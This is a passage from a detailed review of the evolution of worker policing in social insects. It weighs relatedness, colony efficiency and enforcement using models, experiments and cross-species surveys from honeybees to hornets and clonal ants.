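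In stingless bees, whose queens usually mate once, the predicted share of females that become queens is between 14 and 20 per cent, depending on whether workers or queens produce the males. *Melipona* bees come close to this. Their queens are no bigger than workers and grow in identical sealed cells, so the adults cannot use food to control whether a larva becomes a queen or a worker. Wenseleers and colleagues cite figures of 5 to 14 per cent of females becoming queens, while Ratnieks and Wenseleers give figures of up to 20 per cent. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and the workers kill the rest.

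Most other stingless bees rear queens in special large cells. In one of these, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, larvae in worker cells can still develop into dwarf queens, but only 0.6 per cent do. Workers kill most dwarf queens. Dwarfs make up 86 per cent of the queens reared but head only 22 per cent of colonies, so a dwarf is about 4.6 per cent as likely as a normal queen to head a colony.

*Melipona* and *Schwarziana* have similar relatedness within colonies, so relatedness cannot explain why their larvae behave so differently. Workers kill surplus queens in both, so killing alone cannot explain it either. The difference is that *Schwarziana* workers can single out dwarf queens. In *Melipona*, every queen comes from the same kind of cell, and killing does not put one type at a disadvantage.

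Enforcement by workers may not be the whole explanation, because dwarf queens also lay fewer eggs than normal queens. A female is related by 0.5 to her own offspring and by 0.375 to those of a full sister, so if she would lay fewer than 75 per cent as many eggs as a normal queen, she would do better as a worker even if workers did not kill dwarf queens.

Some workers evade enforcement, which is further evidence that workers do not refrain from laying eggs entirely of their own accord. In rare "anarchistic" honeybee colonies, workers lay eggs that other workers fail to remove. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated queenless colonies, where policing has stopped. Some bumblebee workers kill their mother, which ends queen policing.

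### Enforcement from genomes to mutualisms

*Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) makes the broadest case for enforcement. It distinguishes fraternal alliances between relatives, such as insect colonies and the cells of an animal, from egalitarian alliances between non-relatives, such as the genes in a genome and partnerships between species. Kin selection between the partners cannot explain cooperation in an egalitarian alliance, but enforcement occurs in both kinds.

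Their first examples are stretches of DNA called transposable elements, which copy themselves to new places in the genome, harming the organism that carries them. One of these, the P element, spread through American fruit flies in the twentieth century, and within 40 years the flies had evolved a way to silence it. In animals, cells with damaged DNA often destroy themselves before they can become cancerous. Elephants have extra copies of a gene involved in this process, which may be why they die of cancer less often than humans despite having many more cells.

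Enforcement also occurs in partnerships between species, where the two sides are unrelated. The bobtail squid houses bacteria that produce light and keeps out strains that produce none. Fig trees can drop fruits in which a wasp has laid eggs without pollinating the flowers. Across the fig species studied, wasps carry pollen more reliably where the trees drop unpollinated fruits more readily. The insect model predicts a similar pattern, in which stronger policing leads to fewer laying workers.

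Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that such a list depends on where biologists have looked. They therefore built a model for each of six kinds of cooperation and compared what evolves with and without enforcement. In every model, selfishness undermined cooperation, and enforcement evolved under some conditions, though high costs could prevent or weaken it.

The models rest on a formal definition. Suppose an individual has several partners. If *z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the selfishness of partner *i* and *β*<sub>*i*</sub> is how much that partner's behaviour matters to the individual, the selfishness it experiences is

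*y* = Σ *β*<sub>*i*</sub>*z*<sub>*i*</sub>.

An action enforces cooperation if doing more of it reduces *y*, and if it evolved at least partly because a lower *y* benefits the individual or its relatives. Partner choice reduces *β*, as when a squid shuts out dark bacteria. Manipulation reduces *z*, as when an ant pins down a nestmate trying to breed. A worker that eats eggs only to make room for her own is not enforcing cooperation, because any gain in cooperation is a by-product.

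A blog post also titled *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* describes how the project began with cooperation between unrelated partners. The team first thought that such partners cooperate because they are "in the same boat", as the genes of one organism are. After reading the literature, they became convinced that shared interests rarely prevent selfishness by themselves, and they later extended the argument to families.

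Engelhardt and Taborsky agreed that enforcement is central to cooperation but objected to the definition. According to Ågren, Davies and Foster's reply (2020), they preferred the everyday meaning, in which an actor uses force to manipulate another to benefit itself at the other's expense. They also wanted to separate enforcement by harm from enforcement by help. Ågren and colleagues answered that the everyday definition would include predators and parasites, and that harm and help can have identical effects. For example, an animal can favour useful gut bacteria by feeding them or by poisoning their competitors.

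Their objection to the everyday definition is good, but their own definition is so broad that it makes their survey less impressive. They find enforcement at every level of life partly because they count rewards, partner choice and cells that destroy themselves. Worker policing counts as enforcement under either definition, since destroying another worker's eggs is forceful and harms her. Harming and helping still differ in some respects. Once few workers lay, police have few eggs to eat, whereas a host that rewards its partners has to keep rewarding them.

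More recent work, such as *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa* (2025), continues to treat policing as a means of limiting conflict in many kinds of society. The fact that policing is widespread does not show how it relates to kin selection.

### Three meanings of "relatedness explains restraint"

Ågren and colleagues make two claims about enforcement and kin selection that seem hard to reconcile. They write that the two are "not independent explanations for cooperation", because enforcement itself has to evolve and sometimes does so by kin selection. But they also call them "alternative ways of explaining cooperation", because the usual kin selection explanation leaves enforcement out. Whether both claims can be true depends on what it means to say that relatedness explains why workers refrain from laying eggs.

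Kin selection can mean that relatedness favours helping directly. A worker then refrains from laying eggs because her relatives would lose more from her idleness than she would gain from having sons. Enforcement is a rival to this explanation. In the 2004 model, direct benefits to relatives would keep 86 per cent of workers from laying where the queen mates once, but only 46 per cent in the honeybee. Restraint should increase with relatedness under the first explanation and with the effectiveness of policing under the second. Data from ten species favour policing as the explanation for differences among colonies with a queen.

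The answer may also depend on the stage of evolution. Ågren and colleagues note that distinct worker castes seem to have evolved only in lineages whose females mated with one male, where relatedness was high. Multiple mating came later. High relatedness could therefore have led workers to start helping, with enforcement later doing much to keep them helping in species such as the honeybee.

Even so, the contributions of relatedness and policing cannot simply be added, because the effect of policing depends on relatedness. In the threshold calculation, a worker's idleness reduces her fitness only through its effect on her relatives, so a worker with no relatives in the nest loses nothing by being idle. Selection would then favour laying even if only one egg in a million survived, and only perfect policing could remove the incentive. The honeybee threshold is 99.8 per cent rather than 100 because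 a worker's labour benefits her sisters and brothers. Among unrelated workers, imperfect policing would deter laying only if it also harmed the layer herself, for instance by injuring her.

The phrase can also mean that relatedness selects for policing, in which case enforcement is a step in the kin selection explanation and not an alternative to it. Hammond and Keller call worker-policing theory an extension of kin selection theory, and Ågren and colleagues themselves attribute honeybee policing to the low relatedness between workers. They also say that kin selection explanations leave out enforcement. That may be fair for many accounts of cooperation, but biologists have included policing in kin selection explanations of insect colonies since the 1980s.

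*The evolution of competition and policing* (2007) gives a different reason for regarding the two as alternatives, namely that high relatedness promotes altruism while low relatedness favours policing. Frank's general model of policing shows why this contrast does not make them independent. In his model, group members compete for shares of a common resource, and their competition reduces the total. Without policing, the stable level of selfishness is 1 − *r*, where *r* is a member's relatedness to the whole group, including itself. This leaves the group with a fraction *r* of its potential output.

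Suppose that policing costs a member a fraction *c* of its own success. A member that begins to police loses *c* × *r*, because its success is only *r* to begin with. The benefit is *r* × (1 − *r*), the selfishness that policing can remove multiplied by the member's relatedness to those who gain. Policing spreads if the benefit is larger, and since *r* appears on both sides, the condition reduces to

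*r* < 1 − *c*.

Low relatedness favours policing in this model because it leaves more selfishness to suppress. Policing still benefits the police in proportion to their relatedness to the group. The two-mating threshold arises through a different mechanism, which does not depend on any increase in the group's output.

Finally, relatedness can be used to measure the effects of both laying and policing. The 2004 model weights every gain and loss by relatedness, including those that policing changes. Its appendix reaches the same results by other methods. For queenless colonies, one method balances selection between colonies, which favours working, against selection within them, which favours laying. With *h* = 1, the two cancel when a proportion 1 − *r* of workers lay. Another method tracks a rare gene for laying, which stops spreading when 25 per cent of workers lay if queens mate once, or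 50 per cent if they mate twice, as in the table.

Enforcement cannot be a rival to relatedness in this accounting sense, because the accounting includes the effects of enforcement. But the accounting alone does not explain why honeybee workers rarely lay eggs. At the same relatedness of 0.30, it predicts that 54 per cent of workers will lay without policing and that none will with near-perfect policing. Saying only that honeybee restraint obeys Hamilton's rule therefore leaves out policing, which causes the difference between these outcomes.

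Both statements by Ågren and colleagues are therefore defensible. Enforcement is an alternative to the idea that workers refrain because helping benefits them directly, but kin selection still explains why enforcement evolves, at least in honeybees. Enforcement among unrelated partners does not change this, because the enforcers benefit differently. A squid that shuts out bacteria that produce no light gets more light for itself, whereas a honeybee worker that eats another worker's egg, and lays none of her own, gets a small meal and a better chance that the colony will rear her brother.

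In honeybees, kinship is too weak to make most workers refrain from laying eggs but strong enough to make them police each other. One of the models by Ågren and colleagues, of molecules copying themselves inside a primitive cell, gives a similar result. Because the molecules all depend on the cell's survival, selection favours those that limit the copying of others, even though this shared dependence is too weak to stop them from competing.

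## The view that colony efficiency matters more than mating number

When honeybee workers eat each other's eggs, the colony rears more of their brothers, who are closer relatives than the nephews they destroy. Workers of the European hornet (*Vespa crabro*) also eat each other's eggs, but they are less related to their brothers than to their nephews. Foster and Ratnieks give the hornet an effective mating number of 1.11, which makes a worker's relatedness 0.35 to an average nephew and 0.25 to a brother. Each time a brother replaces a nephew, she loses 0.10 in relatedness, as much as a honeybee worker gains when her queen has ten mates.

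Cases like this are the main evidence against the narrow claim that multiple mating favours policing. If hornets police despite their relatedness, they must benefit in some other way, and the same benefit might explain policing in honeybees. The leading candidate is colony efficiency, the rate at which a colony produces new queens and males. Hammond and Keller, who surveyed the parentage of males in 50 species, treat as a separate hypothesis the idea that workers may police whatever their relatedness to the males if unchecked laying lowers efficiency.

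### Policing where the queen mates once

According to Olejarz and colleagues, by 2016 biologists had found policing in every species studied whose queens mate with several males, but also in about 20 per cent of studied species whose queens mate once. Policing can be thorough when queens mate once, as it is in the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*.

The figure of 20 per cent could be too high or too low. Biologists often infer policing from genetic tests showing that the queen produced most of the males, but the workers in those colonies may not have laid eggs. Closer observation can also reveal policing that earlier work missed. Olejarz and colleagues list bumblebees among the insects with little policing, but Zanette, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing*, found a great deal in *Bombus terrestris*, whose queens mate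 once.

They observed ten colonies at the stage when the queen lays male eggs and workers begin to lay too. Workers laid 69 per cent of the eggs, and their nestmates ate about 93 per cent of these, most of them within 20 minutes. All 211 instances of egg-eating they recorded took place in cells known to contain only worker-laid eggs. The queen did about half of the egg-eating and workers did the rest. If the queen had policed alone, at the same rate, about 1.2 worker-laid eggs an hour would have survived, roughly as many as she laid herself. Workers' sons would then have made up half of the males instead of about a tenth.

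Bumblebees, which are related to honeybees, also provide evidence about how policing began. High mating numbers evolved later than social life in bees, and in the closest group of bumblebees whose queens mate more than once, the effective mating number is still below two. Zanette and colleagues therefore think policing can originate without a relatedness difference that favours it, even if such a difference later helps maintain it. On this view, the ancestors of honeybees may have eaten each other's eggs before their queens began to mate many times.

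### Policing among clones

Relatedness opposes policing in a colony with a singly mated queen, but it is usually neutral in the ant *Platythyrea punctata*. Unmated workers can produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, so most colonies consist of genetically identical females, with a relatedness of 1. Kellner (2009), in *When and where to have sex?*, explains that it makes no genetic difference to such a worker whether she or a nestmate reproduces, so one would expect no conflict over who lays. Yet workers form dominance hierarchies, usually only one of them lays, and nestmates attack any others that start to lay.

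Hartmann, Wantia and colleagues (2003), in *Worker policing without genetic conflicts in a clonal ant*, found that these attacks keep the number of egg layers low. They proposed group efficiency as the explanation and tested it by manipulating the number of brood. More egg layers mean more brood for the same workforce to rear, so changing the number of brood directly tests one effect of extra layers. The species is well suited to this question because it should lack the differences in relatedness that complicate comparisons between other insects.

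Genetic differences within colonies may not be completely absent. *Policing and dominance behaviour in the parthenogenetic ant Platythyrea punctata* (2009) suggests that occasional sex, recombination or the adoption of workers from elsewhere could create them and so maintain aggression. Kellner's thesis also describes colonies that fuse and then contain more than one clone. A worker in a mixed colony has a genetic interest in which clone reproduces.

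A second clonal ant, *Cerapachys biroi*, polices for a different purpose. Its colonies have no queens, and their workers alternate between laying and foraging phases. Teseo, Kronauer and colleagues (2013), in *Enforcement of Reproductive Synchrony via Policing in a Clonal Ant*, report that workers kill nestmates that reproduce out of step with the colony. The timing of laying matters here because the ants are clonal, so an ant's eggs are as closely related to her killers as any other ant's eggs are.

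If every egg in a colony is genetically equivalent, workers gain nothing by replacing one with another, so policing can benefit them only if it helps the colony as a whole. Policing in clonal ants is therefore strong evidence that the behavior does not require a relatedness difference, but it is not evidence against kin selection, because the nestmates that benefit are the closest relatives an animal can have.

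### Other benefits of policing

The benefit of policing that biologists discuss most is extra labour. In the 2004 model of Wenseleers and colleagues, an unpoliced colony with a singly mated queen would produce about 17 per cent more if all its laying workers went back to work.

But eating a worker's egg does not make her return to work. A new gene for egg-eating gains from this extra labour only if workers respond to the loss of their eggs by laying less during their own lifetimes, which Olejarz and colleagues think is unlikely. If laying instead declines over many generations, colonies without the gene benefit as much as those with it, so the decline gives the gene no advantage. Attacks on laying workers, as in *Platythyrea*, avoid this problem because they take effect faster.

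Policing does not always increase with the harm done by worker laying, either. In *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, Moore and Liebig (2010) compared large and newly founded colonies of *C. floridanus*. Relatedness stays the same as a colony grows, while worker laying should do the most harm in a small one. Yet workers in large colonies destroyed worker-laid eggs, whereas those in new colonies tolerated them. Policing may be unnecessary in small colonies because laying would do so much harm that workers refrain from it anyway. The chemicals on the eggs' surface also change as the colony grows, so workers in new colonies may lack the information they need to police.

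Extra labour probably doesn't explain worker policing in bumblebees. Zanette and colleagues cite an earlier experiment which found that worker reproduction did little or no harm to the colony.

Foster and Ratnieks proposed that policing benefits workers in a different conflict, over the sex ratio of the brood. Workers are more related to their sisters than to their brothers, so they do better if the colony rears more females than the queen would prefer. In several ant species, workers achieve this by killing males. They appear to wait until the males are larvae because they cannot tell the sex of the queen's eggs, and by then the colony has already fed them. Worker-laid eggs are always male and workers can recognise them, so eating them removes some of the unwanted males before the colony has put much food into them.

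In their main example, workers lay half of all the eggs, and half of the queen's eggs are female. Only a quarter of the brood is then female, whereas the best proportion for workers under a singly mated queen is 60 per cent. Without policing, they have to kill male larvae amounting to 58 per cent of the brood. If they eat the worker-laid eggs first, they have to kill only 17 per cent. How much this saves depends on how much of the food invested in a dead larva the colony can recover:

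- If it recovers everything, policing still requires more than two mates.
- If it loses 10 per cent, the model's equations put the threshold at about 1.5 mates.
- If it loses more than 23 per cent, selection favours policing at any mating number.

The saving is smaller if workers use the recovered food only to rear new queens. It exists only where workers kill male larvae, which biologists have demonstrated in only a few ant species. It also depends on relatedness, since workers kill males to rear closer relatives. Their preference for sisters over brothers is strongest when the queen mates once, which is also when their closer relatedness to nephews than to brothers selects most strongly against policing.

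Some biologists have suggested that worker-laid eggs are less likely to hatch than queen-laid eggs, so eating them would be a form of hygiene that frees space for better eggs. Zanette and colleagues tested this in bumblebees by keeping eggs in wax wells in an incubator, out of reach of the adults. They used genetic tests to confirm that the eggs were male and to identify who had laid them. On average, 61 per cent of queen-laid eggs and 58 per cent of worker-laid eggs hatched. This difference could easily be due to chance, so a lower hatching rate doesn't explain why bumblebees eat workers' eggs.

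Zanette and colleagues favour a more selfish explanation, that workers eat eggs to make room for their own sons. Of the 22 egg-eating workers they dissected, 17 had active ovaries, compared with 36 of 96 workers that they had not seen eating eggs. A worker that replaces a nephew with her own son gains 0.125 in relatedness even when the queen has mated once. The five egg-eaters with inactive ovaries fit this explanation less well, although they may have been preparing to lay later.

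The selfish explanation also does not account for why the workers left the queen's eggs alone. A worker would gain twice as much, 0.25, by replacing a brother with a son, so a selfish layer should prefer to eat the queen's eggs. In a separate experiment, workers destroyed all 24 introduced cells that workers had both built and filled, but only about 75 per cent of cells that the queen had built, filled or both. Workers seem to respond to a mark left by the queen, and competition between layers does not explain why it deters them.

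Zanette and colleagues consider two further explanations less likely for this species. Policing might prevent worker laying from disrupting the colony while it is still growing, but bumblebee workers do not lay at that stage. It might also protect the colony against workers from other nests that enter and lay eggs, but such intruders appear too rare in the wild to explain policing.

### How much efficiency is needed

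Policing can also make a colony less efficient, because workers spend time inspecting cells and sometimes eat the queen's eggs by mistake. But eating eggs also recovers some of the food that went into them. Olejarz and colleagues argue that these gains and losses are unlikely to cancel exactly. The two-mating threshold applies where policing has no effect on efficiency, so they consider it a special case that is unlikely to occur in nature.

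They derived a condition that includes both effects. Let *P* now be the queen's share of the colony's males and *R* the colony's efficiency. A slight increase in policing changes these at rates *P*′ and *R*′. If the queen has *k* mates, selection favours the increase when

*R*′/*P*′ > −(*k* − 2)*R*/(2(2 + *k* + *kP*)).

If the queen already produces 90 per cent of the males (*P* = 0.9) and *R* is 1, the right-hand side with one mate is 1/7.8, or about +0.13. Selection then favours more policing only if it raises efficiency by at least 0.13 per cent for each percentage point it adds to the queen's share. With two mates the right-hand side is zero, so selection favours whatever level of policing makes the colony most efficient. With ten mates it is −8/42, or about −0.19, so policing can spread even if it lowers efficiency, provided the loss is below 0.19 per cent for each percentage point.

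Adding up these requirements over many small steps gives the total gain in efficiency that policing needs for selection to favor it, or the total loss it can cause and still be favored. The last column of the table shows this total for policing that raises the share of males produced by the queen from half to all.

| Mating number (*k*) | Efficiency change per percentage point, at *P* = 0.9 | Total efficiency change, from *P* = 0.5 to *P* = 1 |
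|---|---|---|
| 1 | gain of at least 0.13% | gain of at least 6.9% |
| 2 | any gain | any gain |
| 3 | loss of up to 0.06% | loss of up to 3.4% |
| 10 | loss of up to 0.19% | loss of up to 9.8% |

Mating number still matters when policing affects colony efficiency, because it determines how large a gain policing needs in order to evolve, or how large a loss it can withstand. Policing could evolve in a colony with one father only if it raised efficiency substantially, but it could evolve in a colony with ten fathers even if it lowered efficiency substantially.

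Olejarz and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "minute increases in colony efficiency" can produce policing where queens mate once, and that equally small decreases can prevent it where queens mate many times. Their example for single mating is a dominant gene that makes every worker carrying it police full-time. They assume the queen produces 99 per cent of the males if half the workers police and all the males if every worker does. The gene then spreads if efficiency is 0.1 per cent higher with half the workers policing and 0.31 per cent higher with all the workers policing.

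The required gain in efficiency is so small because few males remain to be secured for the queen if half of the workers can already secure 99 per cent of them. A rare gene for policing gains when the queen carries it and half of the workers police, and loses when the father carries it and all of them police. The gain and the loss cancel except for the males that the second half of the police add to the queen's share. These are only 1 per cent of the males if half of the workers can secure 99 per cent, but a quarter if half of them secure 75 per cent. When efficiency rises in proportion to the number of police, the condition for single mating requires a total gain in efficiency of about 0.25 per cent in the first case and 6.8 per cent in the second.

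The first case is plausible for insects that already police well. In Visscher's honeybee colonies, half of the worker-laid eggs disappeared in less than half an hour, and eggs take about three days to hatch. With half as many policing workers, the eggs would last longer, but almost none would survive to hatch.

It is less realistic for a single gene to create complete policing at once. If policing increases gradually, the requirement in the table applies at every step. A singly mated species then needs a total gain of at least 6.9 per cent for policing to take the queen's share from half to all, so 0.25 per cent would be far too little. Tiny effects cannot explain how gradual policing gets most of the way, but they can decide the outcome once it is nearly complete, because few males are left to replace and relatedness hardly matters.

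The same applies to their example with three mates. If a third of the workers secure 98 per cent of the males and half secure 99 per cent, a gene for policing fails when it lowers efficiency by 0.1 per cent in the first situation and 0.21 per cent in the second. Policing that evolves in small steps from an equal share of males could survive a total efficiency loss of up to 3.4 per cent.

Gains in colony efficiency may therefore well explain why workers police in some species with singly mated queens, but the gains would usually have to be noticeable. Olejarz and colleagues acknowledge that reliable measurements of how policing affects efficiency are hard to find.

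### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Olejarz and colleagues point out that the first models of policing did not use inclusive fitness theory. They also have a mathematical argument, based on genes with large effects, against counting policing as support for the theory. In the exact conditions for these genes, the queen's share of males is multiplied by the colony's efficiency, so one cannot simply add up separate costs and benefits. A gene's ability to spread when rare is also separate from its ability to persist once common.

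Higher efficiency in partly policed colonies can lead to less policing. Suppose that the queen has mated once and that efficiency is 0.26 per cent higher when all workers police than when none do. If it is 0.13 per cent higher when half of them police, policing takes over completely. If it is 0.14 per cent higher, police and non-police coexist, because a gene for not policing does well in colonies where half of the workers police and efficiency is nearly as high as with full policing. Olejarz and colleagues argue that a single linear rule cannot capture such outcomes.

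They had raised similar objections a year earlier, in a model of worker sterility that examined a gene that makes workers stop laying eggs of their own accord. Inclusive fitness theory predicts that single mating should favour such a gene, because workers are then more closely related to the young they help to rear. The model showed no consistent pattern, and sometimes the gene spread only when queens mated twice.

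Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, traced this result to the assumption that the gene makes every worker that expresses it completely sterile. When such a gene is rare and recessive, the colonies in which it is expressed have half of their workers sterile if the queen has mated once and a quarter if she has mated twice. If colonies are most efficient with a quarter of their workers sterile, double mating has an advantage that does not depend on relatedness. The advantage disappears if the gene sterilises only some of the workers that could express it, because single mating can then also produce colonies with a quarter of their workers sterile.

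Davies and Gardner then generated 100,000 random cases by each of five methods, including genes with both weak and strong effects. When a worker's sterility did not reduce other workers' reproduction, they found no case in which sterility could spread only under double mating, but in 4 to 10 per cent of cases, depending on the method, it could spread only under single mating. When sterility did reduce other workers' reproduction, double mating sometimes had the advantage. Davies and Gardner compare this exception to policing, which inclusive fitness theory also expects multiple mating to favour.

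Their reply doesn't answer every objection about policing. Suppose that a colony becomes less efficient when a few of its workers police but more efficient when all of them do. If the queen mates once, and her mate carries a dominant gene for policing, all of the workers can police at once and the colony skips the inefficient stage. If she mates with two males, a rare gene of this kind can make only half of the workers police. Policing could then evolve under single but not double mating, which is the opposite of the usual prediction. Allowing for genes with weaker effects would not remove the difference.

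For genes with small effects, however, the two methods agree exactly. Davies and Gardner started with a model that tracks genes, then rewrote its result in terms of a worker's relatedness to sons, sisters, brothers and nephews. Their condition includes the sons that a sterile worker gives up. A police worker need not give up sons, and without that term the condition becomes the one for policing that Olejarz and colleagues derived without inclusive fitness.

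When efficiency rises, the colony rears more of every kind of young. The table shows what each kind is worth to a worker if the queen produces 90 per cent of the males. Sisters are worth 5 per cent less than usual, because males gain some value relative to females when a tenth of them are workers' sons.

| | One mate | Ten mates |
|---|---|---|
| Sisters | 0.7125 | 0.285 |
| Brothers (90% of males) | 0.225 | 0.225 |
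| Nephews (10% of males) | 0.0375 | 0.015 |
| Total value of the brood | 0.975 | 0.525 |
| Change when a brother replaces a nephew | −0.125 | +0.10 |

With one mate, an efficiency gain of 0.125/0.975, or 0.13, balances the loss from replacing nephews. With ten mates, the gain from replacing nephews can offset an efficiency loss of 0.10/0.525, or 0.19. The gene-tracking model gave these thresholds.

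The calculation also shows why efficiency is not an alternative to kin selection for workers that lay no eggs. If these workers were unrelated to the brood, its total value to them would be zero, and no increase in output would favour policing. So the broad claim, that policing evolves through its effects on relatives, can hold for the hornet and the carpenter ant even though the narrow claim does not.

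Olejarz and colleagues are right that this simple accounting can fail when a gene has a large effect. To test how much that matters for sterility, Davies and Gardner simulated populations in which new genes had effects of any size. The populations still reached the level of sterility predicted by Davies and Gardner's inclusive fitness condition, which fell from 69 per cent with one mate to 58 with two, 51 with three and 48 with four. The simulations did not cover policing, so they don't rule out the unusual outcomes that Olejarz and colleagues describe. Those outcomes would make it harder to predict which species police, but the genes involved would still spread through their effects on the workers' relatives.

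## Do colonies with more fathers police more?

Policing can evolve at any mating number if it raises colony efficiency enough, so a single species such as the hornet cannot show whether mating number matters. The narrow claim predicts that where workers are more related to the queen's sons than to each other's sons, worker policing will be more common and fewer males will be workers' sons. Biologists have looked for this trend among species and among colonies of the same species.

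Both kinds of comparison assume that a queen uses sperm from all her mates at the same time. If she used up one male's sperm before starting on the next, most workers alive at any time would be full sisters, and ten matings would give them little more reason to police than one. Stürup, Nash and colleagues (2014), in *Sperm mixing in the polyandrous leaf-cutting ant Acromyrmex echinatior*, tested this assumption in an ant whose queens always mate with several males. They identified the fathers of workers in nine colonies on two dates 57 days apart, of workers in four colonies over periods of up to 13 months, and of eggs in three colonies over at least a year. The fathers' shares of the offspring did not change significantly in any colony. In honeybees and army ants, too, the sperm of different males mixes completely within months of mating. Mating number is therefore a reasonable guide to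 relatedness in these insects.

### Two surveys with opposite results

In 2004, Hammond and Keller looked for the trend in genetic data on 16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps. They included only colonies with a living queen and only species whose workers have ovaries. For each species they used the proportion of males that were workers' sons, and the difference between workers' relatedness to workers' sons and their relatedness to queens' sons. Closely related species resemble each other for many reasons, so the 50 species are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. They therefore compared neighbouring branches of the family tree and tested whether differences in relatedness were associated with differences in the proportion of workers' sons.

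They found no such link. The relatedness argument predicts that workers should produce a larger share of the males when they are more closely related to workers' sons, but the slope was slightly negative, at −2.14, and could have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.13). If relatedness had completely determined who produced the males, the slope would have been 5.48. The result was also negative when they split the species by whether workers were more closely related to workers' sons or to the queen's sons, and when they included variation within species.

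The pattern was weak in the underlying counts. Workers produced less than a tenth of the males in 30 of the 43 species where they were more related to workers' sons than to the queen's, and in six of the remaining seven.

Two years later, Wenseleers and Ratnieks published a survey of over 100 species and came to the opposite conclusion. According to Ratnieks and Wenseleers's summary of the results, among the 48 species with data on policing, worker policing was more common where workers are more related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, while queen policing was less common. Among the 90 species with data on male parentage, workers' sons averaged 0.14 per cent of adult males where workers are more related to the queen's sons and 14 per cent where they are more related to other workers' sons. Both trends remained after accounting for the evolutionary relationships between species.

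The disagreement is partly due to the small number of independent comparisons. Hammond and Keller's two-group test had only three, because one group contained just seven species, several of them close relatives. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* attributes their negative result to this shortage.

But a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation, because Hammond and Keller's main test used all 50 species. Its slope and *t*-value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −5.0 to 0.7, which excludes the slopes of 2 to 4 that they counted as a moderate effect. The estimated slope was also in the opposite direction to the predicted trend. The later survey must therefore have found the trend because of added species, corrections to the data or differences in method.

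Hammond and Keller used too high a figure for the proportion of males that are workers' sons in at least one species, the German wasp (*Vespula germanica*), whose queens mate with several males. One colony appeared to contain many workers' sons, but they overlooked genetic evidence suggesting that its workers were the daughters of two different queens. If so, only one of its 40 males was definitely a worker's son. Such errors matter because they analysed the proportions on a logarithmic scale, where the difference between 1 and 10 per cent counts as much as the difference between 10 and 100 per cent.

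### What the parentage of males can show

The parentage of adult males is only indirect evidence of policing. If workers lay a proportion *E* of the male eggs, and nestmates eat a proportion *P* of those eggs but none of the queen's, then the proportion of males that are workers' sons is

*E*(1 − *P*)/(1 − *EP*).

The share of adult males that are workers' sons is 1 per cent if workers lay 1 per cent of the male eggs and nestmates eat none, and about 1 per cent if workers lay half of the male eggs and nestmates eat 99 per cent of those worker-laid eggs. A genetic test on adult males therefore cannot distinguish a colony without policing from one with almost perfect policing.

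Workers' sons may also be rare because the queen eats the eggs or because the workers are sterile. Hammond and Keller mention some stingless bees whose workers cannot lay eggs, and others that biologists still need to observe for egg-eating or attacks. Ratnieks and Wenseleers note that in some fungus-growing ants with singly mated queens, workers' sons are rare but nobody knows whether policing occurs. The 30 species that seem to contradict the relatedness argument therefore cannot all be counted as cases of worker policing.

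The argument also does not require workers to produce most of the males whenever the queen has mated once, because queen policing and the drawbacks of laying can still keep workers' sons rare. A species whose queens mate many times and whose workers have many sons would be a more serious problem. The average of 0.14 per cent suggests that such species are rare, although the red honey ant may be one.

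Wenseleers and Ratnieks avoided some of these difficulties by comparing policing itself in 48 species, but their comparison depends on which species biologists have chosen to observe. Hammond and Keller suspect that most known cases come from multiply mated bees and wasps because the relatedness argument led biologists to look there. Looking there more often would increase the number of known cases in multiply mated species, but not the proportion of those species that police. The proportion would be too high only if biologists also left out multiply mated species in which they looked for policing and found none.

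A more serious problem is that groups with different mating numbers also differ in many other ways, as Bonckaert, van Zweden and colleagues (2011) point out in *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction*. Controlling for the family tree prevents biologists from counting the same evolutionary change repeatedly, but it does not show which of several traits that changed together caused the difference in policing.

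### The red wasp

The wasp subfamily Vespinae suits such comparisons because its species have similar life cycles but differ greatly in how many males a queen mates with. The table combines figures from *A Test of Worker Policing Theory* and from Ratnieks and colleagues. *Dolichovespula* includes the tree wasp and the saxon wasp, and *Vespula* includes the common wasp.

| Group | Mating number | Males that are workers' sons | Who polices | Workers per colony |
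|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornets (3 species) | 1.00–1.13 | 0% | Workers, in the species tested | 44–550 |
| *Dolichovespula* (6 species) | 1.00–1.35 | 3–35% | Queen, often with workers | 59–378 |
| Red wasp (*Vespula rufa*) | 1.50 | 11% | Queen and workers | 57 |
| Other *Vespula* (4 species) | 1.90–7.14 | 0–0.6% | Workers, in the species tested | 1,000 or more |

Biologists could use the red wasp to test a prediction made in advance. Its colonies are much smaller than those of the other *Vespula* species in the table, and biologists suspected that its queens mated less often. If so, its workers should police less than workers of the other species.

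Researchers collected 23 colonies in Lancashire, most of them from 2002 to 2004 and the rest in the 1970s. The mating number was 1.50, the lowest known in *Vespula*, partly because the mates of queens that mated more than once fathered very unequal shares of the daughters. Workers' sons made up 11 per cent of the males whose parentage could be determined. They came from six of the 13 colonies tested, where workers produced between 6 and 51 per cent of the males.

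The researchers also filmed two colonies, in which workers laid 28 eggs and queens laid 204. By the end of the 24-hour trials, 9 of the worker-laid eggs and 199 of the queen-laid eggs remained. Queens had eaten 11 of the missing worker-laid eggs, so workers had eaten only 8. In the common wasp, by contrast, none of 120 worker-laid eggs transferred from other colonies survived a day, and workers did all the policing. The transfer cannot account for the difference, because 80 of 120 queen-laid eggs moved in the same way survived.

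As predicted, workers police less in the red wasp than in the common wasp. However, the difference in relatedness between the two supports the theory less than it seems to. A red wasp worker loses about 0.04 in relatedness whenever a brother replaces an average nephew. With a mating number of 1.90, a common wasp worker also loses, though by a little under 0.01. The researchers treat 1.90 as statistically indistinguishable from two. Relatedness can explain why selection opposes policing more strongly in the red wasp, but some other benefit, perhaps a small gain in efficiency, must explain why common wasp workers police so thoroughly.

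Colony size is another possible explanation, because a queen can do much of the policing herself in a small nest. The red wasp differs from the common wasp in both colony size and mating number, so we cannot separate the two effects by comparing them. Hornet queens mate about as often as *Dolichovespula* queens, yet workers' sons are absent from hornet colonies, so mating number is not decisive.

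### Colonies of the same species

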